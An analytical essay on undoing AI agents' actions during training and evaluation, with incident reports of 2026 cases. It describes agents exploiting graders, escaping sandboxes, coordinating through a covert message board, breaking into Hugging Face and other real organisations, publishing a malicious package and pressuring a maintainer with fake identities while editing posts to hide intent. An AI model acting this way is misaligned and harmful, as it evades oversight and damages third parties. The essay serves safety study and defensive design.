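Sagas are also difficult to use against reward exploits because a saga aborts before its last step, whereas a designer often discovers an exploit long after the episode has finished. By then the last step has happened too, and some of the other compensations may have expired. Kang and colleagues' scheme for scoring tool calls has a separate tier for actions that are reversible only while some condition holds. A purchase with a 24-hour refund period is reversible when the episode ends but not when an audit finds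 the exploit three weeks later.

### The output commit problem

Restoring programs after a crash raises a similar difficulty. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes systems in which several programs exchange messages and save checkpoints. When one program crashes, it restarts from a checkpoint, which can force others to go back as well. If the sender of a message rolls back to before it sent the message, the receiver has to roll back to before the message arrived. Otherwise, the receiver has a record of a message that the sender has no record of sending. In the worst case, rollbacks spread until every program is back at the beginning.

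A system cannot roll back the outside world. For example, a printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has paid out. So before the system releases any output, it must make sure that it can always return to the state that output came from. The survey calls this the output commit problem.

Saving enough information to rebuild the state from which a message was sent, after any failure, solves the problem for crashes but not for reward exploits. After a crash, the goal is to recover the original run, and the survey covers only programs that fail by stopping. A designer who finds an exploit wants a different run, in which the agent never sent the email, and saved information can't provide one. A training system therefore has to follow a stricter rule and release nothing that the designer might later want to withdraw. Since a grader's mistake can go unnoticed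 for weeks, the safest policy is often to release nothing.

Recovery systems also save each incoming message before a program uses it, because the message may not be sent again, and they replay it after a crash. A designer can record a live service's replies in the same way, but the recording works only if the agent makes the same requests, and after a few weight updates the agent may make different ones.

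### Reversibility classes for agents

*Revisable by Design* applies these ideas to language-model agents. Zhai and colleagues write an agent's context and world state at time t as a pair (Eₜ, Wₜ), where E stands for epistemic. Cutting back E without restoring W is risky, because an agent whose context now ends just before it sent an email has no record of the email and may send it again.

The paper assigns each action a to one of four classes:

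- Idempotent (I): the action leaves W unchanged, as reading a file does.
- Reversible (R): an exact inverse a⁻¹ exists, so that doing a and then a⁻¹ leaves everything as it was.
- Compensable (K): no exact inverse exists, but a further action can bring W to an acceptable state, as when a correction follows a mistaken email.
- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive, as with deleting the only copy of some data.

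The first class's name, "idempotent", is misleading because in mathematics an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The paper gives this as the formal condition. Deleting the malformed orders satisfies it, because a second deletion finds nothing left to delete. The definition in words, that W stays unchanged, is the one to use.

Zhai and colleagues call an outcome acceptable if it fits the user's changed request. This definition needs care when the cause is a reward exploit, because the people affected may include strangers who never made a request, and a correction that satisfies the designer may not satisfy them.

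The reversibility ratio of a task T is the fraction of its available tools that belong to the first two classes:

ρ(T) = (number of I and R tools) / (number of tools).

The paper then states that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with an unavoidable cost. This does not follow from the definition, because ρ is based on the tools an agent has, not the calls it makes. The paper's own benchmark is a counterexample. Its first compensable action comes at step nine, so the first nine steps contain one costly action, but the formula gives at least 6.75 at ρ = 0.25. In training, the formula could also give too low a number. If an exploit works by sending email, training makes email more frequent while ρ stays the same.

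After the user changes the request, the main theorem's rule is to roll back to the step just before the earliest K or X action that conflicts with the new request. The proof plausibly assumes that going back further never reduces the compensation needed or the work wasted. It also assumes that a partial run fits the new request whenever all of its K and X actions do. Zhai and colleagues defend this second assumption as a reasonable approximation, because a language model can redo its reasoning from the remaining context.

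For reward exploits, that second assumption can easily fail, because the cheating may be reversible. Suppose an agent rewrites a test file at step 2 and emails the false result at step 4. The rule picks out the email and returns to step 3, which leaves the rewritten test in place. A designer would instead have to search for the earliest wrong action of any class. The published algorithm also runs its inverses and compensations from earliest to latest, the opposite of a saga's order. It would therefore mishandle the setting that went from 0 to 1 to 2.

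The classification is more useful than the theorems. Once an agent has taken a K or X action, a better planner can't remove the resulting loss. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

### Five tool calls

Suppose an agent has to set up a data-processing job. It reads a settings file, edits it, inserts a row in the job database, emails the colleague who will use the results, and buys an hour of computing time from an outside company. The file and the database belong to the designer.

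| Call | Gray's class | Class in Zhai and colleagues | During the episode | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Needs no log record | Idempotent | Runs at once | Nothing to undo |
| Edit the file | Protected | Reversible | Changes a private copy | Software discards the copy |
| Insert a row | Protected | Reversible | Stays in an open transaction | Database removes the row |
| Send an email | Real | Compensable | Waits in an outbox | Software deletes the message |
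| Buy computing time | Real | Compensable while the company allows cancellation, then irreversible | Waits in an outbox | Software deletes the order |

Three of the five tools are idempotent or reversible, so ρ = 0.6. If an agent sent 96 emails and called each of the other four tools once, ρ would still be 0.6, although 97 of its 100 calls would be to tools that are neither idempotent nor reversible.

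The scheme in Kang and colleagues is stricter about outside actions. It puts actions that use up a resource in one tier and external side effects in another, and gives both a reversibility score of zero. The used hour of computing fits the first tier and the email fits the second. This seems the safer classification for an exploit discovered late, since the colleague may have acted on the email before any correction arrives.

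*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a system that runs agents' tool calls as transactions. It divides each transaction into preparing, validating, and committing or aborting. The agent makes all five calls in the preparation phase. Only the agent can see its edit and its row during this phase. The software queues the email and the purchase and returns a message saying so.

Validation comes next and covers the five calls together. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks ordinary, and only the sequence shows that the key may leak.

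If the check succeeds, the software records the decision to commit, then publishes the edited file and the new row. It places the order next and sends the email last, although the agent asked for the email first. If the company refuses the order, the software can delete the row, then restore the file, and it doesn't send the email. If the email had gone first, the colleague would have been told about a job that doesn't exist and would have needed a correction.

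Staging is only as good as the check before the commit. If a passing score triggers the commit and the agent has fooled the grader, the software will release the exploit's effects along with the legitimate ones. Somebody has to accept this risk in deployment, because users want their emails sent, but during training the designer can abort after scoring, even when the score looks right.

### When an action cannot wait

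The software can hold back the purchase in this example because nothing later in the episode depends on it. Suppose the agent also has to run the job on the machine it bought, and the grader checks the output. The agent then needs the machine's address, which the company sends only after receiving the order.

Let aᵢ be an outside action, rᵢ the outside world's real reply to it, and aⱼ a later call that uses rᵢ. The software releases aᵢ only after deciding to commit, and the reply comes only after the release. The agent can't make call aⱼ until it has the reply, and the software can't decide to commit until the agent has finished. So each of these events has to come before the next:

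decision to commit → release of aᵢ → reply rᵢ → call aⱼ → decision to commit.

No ordering works, because the decision would have to come before itself. If the score depends on the reply, the same loop arises with the score in place of aⱼ. *Remote Procedure Call (RPC) Within Transactions* describes this as a deadlock. A program can't send its request to another machine until the transaction is sure to succeed, but it may not know whether the transaction will succeed until it has the response.

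An outside action can wait only if no later call and no part of the score uses its real reply, rᵢ. In that case there is no loop, and the software can return a standard acknowledgement and keep the action in the outbox for as long as the designer likes.

"Reply" has to include anything the agent later observes as a result of the action. If an agent posts to a public forum and then loads the page to check, a staged post will be missing. The private copy solves this problem for local files, because later reads go to the copy, but a designer has no private copy of somebody else's forum.

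When the episode does need a reply, the designer can simulate it. For the purchase, the designer could return an invented receipt and run the job on a spare machine in the laboratory. ToolEmu is a more elaborate simulator, which Kang and colleagues describe as emulating tool calls in a sandbox before deployment. The simulation will contain mistakes, and an agent may learn to earn reward from them. But that exploit stays inside the designer's systems, where regrading, rollback and reset can deal with it.

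The designer can instead let the purchase go through immediately, under a spending limit and with a cancellation ready. Some transactional software allows an irreversible call mid-transaction by guaranteeing that the transaction will not abort. A designer can't sensibly give that guarantee for an episode whose score may later prove false. Group-based training also multiplies the purchases, because eight attempts at the task make eight of them.

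For some tasks, the only option is to drop them. An agent learning to negotiate with strangers by email is supposed to learn from their replies. If the strangers are simulated, the agent may learn to persuade the simulator instead of people, and real strangers have not agreed to take part in its training.

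## Case report: OpenAI's agents and the shared package server, April to July 2026

Holding back outside actions works only if the agent has no other route to the outside. OpenAI's research sandboxes had such a route, through a server that supplied agents with software. Most programs use packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public collections on the internet. OpenAI did not want its agents to contact those collections directly, so it ran a package server, using a product called Artifactory, that fetched packages and kept copies for the agents.

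OpenAI gave each run its own sandbox, but many runs reached the package server with the same login. A file one agent left on the server stayed there after the episode ended, and agents working on unrelated tasks could read it. Engineers would call the server a shared service, meaning a system that many sandboxes can reach and that remains after each sandbox is gone.

Both training runs and evaluations used the server. Evaluations measure what a model can do, so their scores do not change its weights. The problems began during training, and the worst damage happened during evaluations.

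Almost everything known about the training runs comes from OpenAI. Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at the company: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers only 26 June to 13 July. It excludes the training incidents, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the clean-up, and the investigators did not check OpenAI's report.

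*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, complains that the company's technical report quotes almost no reasoning from the models or the staff. OpenAI's shorter summary quotes the models, but OpenAI chose the quotations. The company had an interest in downplaying the incident, although it admits to several missed warnings.

### Training: missing files and stray notes

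The earliest file that OpenAI has confirmed agents wrote to this server in 2026 dates from 20 April. OpenAI does not explain that file, but it does explain a later one. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. Its sandbox had no internet access, which made the task impossible as written, though OpenAI had not intended that. The agent kept trying, and it left a file on the package server during a failed attempt to get online through it.

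Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May, agents exploring the server found such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The login the agents used to download packages also let them write files, so they could create the board without breaking into anything.

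Data left in the orders database accidentally misled agents in later episodes, whereas the leftovers on the package server contained messages. OpenAI found other cases in training in which an agent wrote a note into a shared system, often as a memory aid, and agents that later read it inferred that other agents were present. Such a note may earn no reward but can still give later agents a way to work together.

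On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. That evening, other agents, which had limited internet access through a separate service, made the earliest confirmed changes to an outside platform. The platform was Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. At 20:04 UTC they wrote a file to one user's account, and 11 minutes later they asked the site to create a new repository. By 20:53 they had a small web application running on the site. They also requested access to two restricted datasets.

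OpenAI describes this only as an "unrelated research workload" and does not say whether it was training. It has found no evidence that the workload led to the July intrusion. The workload still matters for reversibility because, more than six weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI's agents had made changes that resetting OpenAI's own machines could not remove.

An internal team noticed the board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. The people who led the response to the July outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

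### Exploits that earned reward

Other exploits in training did raise the score. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It used a flaw in this setup to obtain the original, which it copied into its answer. The grader rewarded the answer, and training reinforced the behaviour.

Another agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a locally hosted social media site. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent explored the machine, took full control of it and changed the time. OpenAI says that in cases like these the model received a positive reward, which can reinforce further probing of the infrastructure.

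Impossible tasks are especially bad for this kind of learning. Suppose eight agents attempt a task whose essential file is missing. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing. If one gets the file through an exploit and scores 1, it has an advantage of 0.875, and each of the seven honest failures has −0.125. A task with no honest solution therefore affects training only when an agent cheats, and training then rewards only the cheating. OpenAI has not published the method it used, but any method that compares attempts at the same task would have a similar effect.

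OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind the July intrusion. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant in a run of this kind, but the more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

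OpenAI says the reinforcement may have contributed to the model's later conduct, and the evidence supports little more than that. The model was also becoming more capable and more persistent during training, and either change could increase probing. A second run with the same tasks but no reward for exploits would help separate these causes, but OpenAI reports no such run.

### Evaluation: an outage, a rebuild and a return

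ExploitGym is a cybersecurity evaluation with 898 tasks. In each, the agent must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the most its models could do.

On 26 June, agents in this evaluation used a flaw in the package server to gain administrator rights on it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. By late on 4 July, the agents' traffic had made the server unavailable.

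Responders took the server offline on 5 July, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, without the shared login and with the known flaws blocked. The rebuild also wiped the message board, although that was not its purpose. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. By 16:01 that day, they had a new message board on the rebuilt server, where they left messages in a different way than before. The agents that set it up ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed.

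The habit of using a message board may have survived in the model's weights after the notes were gone. OpenAI suggests something similar, saying that reinforcement during training probably made the idea of a message board more evident to the model. This is plausible but unproven, because the agents in May had started a board with no earlier one to learn from, and the July agents could have done the same. OpenAI could have tested the explanation by running a checkpoint from before May on the rebuilt server, but it describes no such test.

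The rebuilt server was also unsafe, because it had flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Repeating the reset would have cleared the notes each time but left those flaws in place.

The response on 5 July repaired the server and left the model in use. OpenAI at first took a similar view of the intrusion that followed. It says in its page of running updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it initially understood the intrusion primarily as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The label matters in practice because the normal response to a security fault does not include asking what the model has learned.

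Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the second board between 8 and 13 July, that they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These counts are better supported than the account of training because the investigators had over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

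### The intrusion and its score

Between 10 and 13 July, agents combined exposed login tokens with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain increasing access. They ran their own code on 41 production workers, which process datasets that users upload, and took full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They downloaded four private code repositories, obtained passwords and keys for several internal systems, and copied some private data into public datasets on the site. Most of the activity came from the internal research model, with a smaller part from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells.

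Agents also altered a private code repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposed change that, much like a staged one, takes effect only if the owners accept it. The change never reached Hugging Face's running software, but opening the request triggered an automated job that ran on the company's systems before anybody had reviewed the proposal.

Agents on the board mostly discussed the hardest tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

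Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) interprets the figure as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve the difficult tasks. Part of the explanation may be that an agent with a solvable task can finish it and stop, so it has less time and less reason to look for help. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it allowed them more reasoning. Under either explanation, removing the unsolvable tasks would have removed much of the pressure to cheat. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty tasks in training, but that small errors are difficult to eliminate at the scale of its runs.

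OpenAI concludes that the agents carried out the intrusion "for no improvement on evaluation score". Most of them had already worked out the correct flag by a shortcut. Some had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They kept attacking Hugging Face because of that second check, in many cases for days, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it.

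This is a problem for any plan that relies on correcting scores. The agents were responding to a grader they had read about, so how the real grader scored the intrusion did not affect what they did. Because this was an evaluation, their scores did not change the model's weights either. If they submitted flags obtained by the shortcut, regrading could correct OpenAI's estimate of what the model can do, but the intrusion itself earned no credit that regrading could remove.

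### A different model and an old key

During the intrusion, agents also broke into the package server again, and on 13 July they obtained the secret key it used to verify administrators. Some of that key material remained in server storage that anyone on the network could read.

On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different internal model found it. They used it to create a new administrator credential, which the server accepted. The earlier agents had not needed to leave a program running or keep an account open. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this second model as in the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI adds that the second model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

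Even if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion on 14 July and immediately locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, the key material would still have been on the server five days later, and the second model could still have used it. Rolling the first model back to April would not have removed the key material either.

When the board returned on 8 July, OpenAI had wiped the server but was still using a model that had trained alongside the old board. On 19 July, the model was new to the incident, but the server still held what earlier agents had left. Resetting only the server or replacing only the model would therefore have left a way for the board to return, and doing both helps only if nothing else uses the old environment in the meantime.

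The 19 July case is the clearer of the two, because the agents used specific material that earlier agents had left. However, OpenAI does not say whether the second model had also trained while a message board existed, so habits learned in training may have helped it find that material. The outside investigators did not examine this episode.

The agents gained administrator control of a cluster, a group of linked machines, that supported OpenAI's research sandboxes. Agents that day also read 956 stored passwords and keys and created network equipment that may have exposed a limited part of the research infrastructure to the internet. An alert about unusual activity on the package server finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation.

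### What the clean-up could reach

OpenAI's response over the following days used most of the available undo operations, and each worked on a different part of the problem.

| Effect | Operation that reaches it | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for exploits in training | Regrading | Reviewed old episodes, but does not report re-scoring them |
| Behaviour the model had learned | Locking or rolling back its weights | Locked the weights by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July |
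| Behaviour passed on to derivative models | The same step for every such model | Stopped their training and use as well |
| Notes, accounts and programs on OpenAI's servers | Environment reset | Disabled 311 repositories, removed 22 administrator accounts and started rebuilding a cluster |
| Private data copied from Hugging Face | None | Contacted Hugging Face and began removing the agents' files from an outside account |
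| Hugging Face's response work | None | Shared what it had found |

Regrading could change the scores of episodes in which exploits had earned reward, but it would do little for impossible tasks. In the example with eight attempts, changing the exploit's score from 1 to 0 makes all eight scores equal, which leaves no training signal to discourage the exploit. A score of −1 would discourage it, with an advantage of −0.875, but would also give each honest failure an advantage of +0.125. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that also reward an agent for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If one of the seven honest agents reported the missing file and scored 1, while the exploit scored −1, the mean would be 0 and the report would have an advantage of 1, so training would favor reporting the problem over failing quietly.

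Locking the weights was a cruder remedy, but probably the right one for a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. It was harder to complete than it sounds. On 29 July, six days after the reported lockdown, staff found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. OpenAI also had to stop derivative models, because locking one set of weights does not affect models already built from it. A laboratory that wants to use checkpoint rollback therefore needs a record of every copy of a checkpoint and every model derived from it, much like the records Davies and Bjork proposed for values in a database.

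There is some evidence that developers can train the behaviour away. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the newer model, describes a test, based on the incident, that gives agents a difficult or impossible task. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permitted limits in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on LessWrong, replies that the difference between the two models is only two- to threefold in realistic work settings, and argues that this pattern suggests OpenAI has been suppressing individual behaviours without fixing their cause. The drop to zero is still a good result on the test, but a developer would naturally train against this behaviour after such an incident. The comparison is also between two separate models, so it does not measure what regrading would have done to the model that attacked Hugging Face.

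The reset was the most thorough part of the response. Besides dealing with the repositories and accounts, responders shut down six running programs that agents had created, reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised, and started rebuilding the cluster, a database and the storage systems. They eventually removed the package server from the research sandboxes. Somebody would still have to replace the hundreds of passwords the agents had read, because rebuilding a system does not cancel stolen passwords.

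The clean-up also delayed training. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and did not restart one large run until 28 August. OpenAI has since isolated its sandboxes more tightly, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the incident showed isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

### The other company's week

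Hugging Face had to respond without the transcripts in which the agents planned and carried out the attack. OpenAI had them but did not connect them with the intrusion until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had detected the intruder, removed it and published an account. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face says it does not know which model was behind the attack.

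Its staff therefore reconstructed events from their own records, which contained more than 17,000 logged actions. They first tried to analyze the records with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which they say did in hours what would usually take days. If OpenAI had known to look for its transcripts and share them, some of this work would have been unnecessary.

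Hugging Face also closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected passwords and keys, and began replacing others as a precaution. It hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, so it had little to restore there. Most of the work was finding out what had happened and making sure that stolen credentials no longer worked. It left some of this work to its users, advising them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

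The copied data is a separate loss. Hugging Face can remove the copies that agents placed in public datasets, but not any copies others have already downloaded. Some of the private material was test data for AI models, which is less useful for testing once outsiders have seen it.

Outsiders other than Hugging Face were also affected. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news report from 26 September, says that a wider review of training and evaluation led OpenAI to notify dozens of third parties. Some cases involved what the company calls "agent spam", in which agents post information on other people's websites and may alter existing content, leaving posts or changes to clean up.

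The review also found that agents had sent some of OpenAI's own training and evaluation data to outside services.

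## Other incident reports: a training cluster, a public package registry and real organisations

OpenAI's agents did their worst damage during evaluations, but an earlier report describes side effects during training. The agent was ROME, a coding agent that its developers trained on servers at the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud. *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical paper on ROME and its training software, describes the side effects in two paragraphs.

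### Mining on the training servers

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from servers used to train the agent ROME. Some of it came from attempts to reach the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. In one case, the agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine.

The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. When the alerts kept recurring at irregular intervals, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. The prompts contained no request for mining or outside connections, and the agent needed neither to complete its tasks.

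That makes it doubtful that this was a reward exploit. ROME's programming tasks used tests to check the agent's work, and mining doesn't help a program pass a test. The incident is closer to the earlier example of an agent that fills a shared disk while honestly repairing an import program. *Let It Flow* calls the acts "instrumental side effects" of training, which implies that they were steps towards some goal, but it identifies no goal that the mining served.

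Training could still have encouraged the mining by accident if the agent mined during episodes that it also passed. This is a guess, because the account doesn't include scores for those episodes or how often the agent mined at different stages of training. If the agent passed those episodes honestly, regrading would not change the results. The developers would need a separate penalty for mining, and they could add one only after noticing the mining, which they did through the firewall rather than their training curves.

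The rival explanation is that somebody else's software did the mining. The timestamps count against a simple break-in, because an intruder working independently of the agent would be unlikely to produce traffic that kept matching particular episodes. They are much weaker evidence against a malicious package. Coding agents install packages all the time, and if one contained a hidden mining program, the traffic would start during an episode, just after a command the agent had issued. It would recur whenever a task required the same package, which could look irregular from outside.

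ROME's developers drew task material from more than 20,000 public code repositories, so the agent handled a lot of code that they had not written. They later planted harmful files and vulnerable packages in test tasks themselves. The mining could have come from the agent or from code in its tasks. The outside connection was probably the agent's own doing, because the paper reports that the agent both set it up and used it. The agent's commands would probably settle the question, but the account quotes none of them.

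The cause of the mining affects which remedy would work. If the agent had learned to mine, restoring an older checkpoint might stop it. If a package was responsible, an agent restored from any checkpoint would install the package again.

ROME's training software includes a reset command that returns a sandbox to its default state, which should remove a mining program running inside it. A reset cannot recover the computing time the program used. The paper also mentions higher costs and legal and reputational risks. The paper does not describe what passed over the outside connection, but a reset could not retrieve any data sent over it. The developers responded by building tasks with hidden security traps and training on examples of safe behaviour. One of their rules forbids agents from carrying out irreversible operations without explicit permission.

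### Anthropic's evaluation runs

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its records for similar intrusions. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, one of Anthropic's Claude models broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

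Each run was an exercise in which the model had to find a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the machines online. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the environment.

In the four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook it for a fictional company of the same name. The agents obtained credentials and reached a live production database with several hundred rows of data. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) adds that the most aggressive run downloaded all the users' email addresses, changed records and deleted a user account. The company can recreate the account if it kept a backup, but it cannot undo the download of the addresses.

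The agent also found accounts in the company's system with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. If so, separate runs had been sharing the company's database, much as runs shared OpenAI's package server, except that OpenAI owned its server and could wipe it.

In another incident, an internal research model lost access to its target machine when the exercise shut it down after 24 hours. The model searched for a replacement, scanning about 9,000 systems, and broke into one company's application, where it downloaded files and left a script for remote control. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Most of the scanned systems probably needed no repair, but somebody had to find and remove the script.

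Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so some damage had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic initially reached had not detected anything, so they would not have known to replace any stolen passwords.

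The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. An environment reset would have fixed this, but nobody was watching. The agent tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the evaluation software kept it running. The agent eventually broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information.

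Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. Software picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and Claude found no other case of similar severity. This is reassuring about Anthropic's training, but the software looked for signs of internet access, so it might miss an agent that damaged an internal system.

### A package that ran on 15 systems

The remaining incident shows most clearly that deleting something does not undo its effects. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers download code. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

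Removing the package prevented further downloads from the registry but did not affect the copies already running. One of those copies sent a security company's login credentials to a collection point that the agent had set up, and the agent used them to enter the company's live database.

A full clean-up therefore depends on several parties. PyPI can delete its copy, the operators of the 15 systems can reset their machines, the security company can replace its credentials, and Anthropic can delete whatever its transcripts recorded. None of them can undo the exposure of the stolen information. PyPI acted fastest, but it could do nothing about the machines that had already run the code.

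The damage could easily have been worse. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check whether they are dangerous. Most copies therefore ran on machines prepared for harmful code. A package that ordinary programmers had a reason to install could have reached many more machines in the same hour, with no sandbox to contain it.

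An outbox that held the upload, as in a transactional system, would have prevented all 15 executions. The exercise could still have continued if Anthropic had supplied an imitation registry and a simulated user to install the package.

### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the evaluation. The models had instructions to attack something and had been told that nothing around them was real. They kept to their assigned task throughout, and Anthropic saw no sign of any other goal.

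None of the incidents would have happened if the connection had been closed. Clear instructions would also have helped. When Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's run from an intermediate point, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced that to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. In replays of the research model's run that included a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model used the command every time, within four turns of losing its target.

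Anthropic's September assessment nevertheless withdraws much of the July judgement. It concludes that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When separate copies of the model saw each tool result from the package incident in isolation, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% that way. Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan and replayed it from there. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead roughly 45% of the time, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped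 it from uploading by the original route.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less dependable than it did in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

A purely operational explanation also has trouble accounting for differences between models. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by exceeding the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the absolute rates are probably too high. But all three models faced the same kind of exercise, and a configuration error alone would not explain why Mythos 5 took such actions so much more often.

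So the open connection made the damage possible, and the model's behaviour made it much more likely. Better alignment might have prevented the upload, but correcting the model after the package was public would not have helped the 15 systems.

### The UK test with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that it could measure what a capable attacker might achieve. It also had the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, the test consisted of 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

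Mythos 5 caused 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's July review found a much lower rate of break-ins, about one run in 23,500. That rate should not reassure anyone who plans to give agents live tools, because it comes from a large and varied set of exercises, whereas every agent in AISI's test had an open connection and a hard task.

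In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), this activity lasted 34 hours.

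AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

The maintainer checked the proposal and rejected it, so it never took effect. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm, though it says that some actions had limited effects and several attempts nearly succeeded. The maintainer cannot recover any time spent on fake contributors, even if nobody counts that as damage.

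An agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and agents in later runs found and used them. This material was outside AISI's machines, so AISI needed GitHub's help to delete it and to notify the people the agents had contacted.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI says the prompt does not fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in runs where agents had the instructions they needed.

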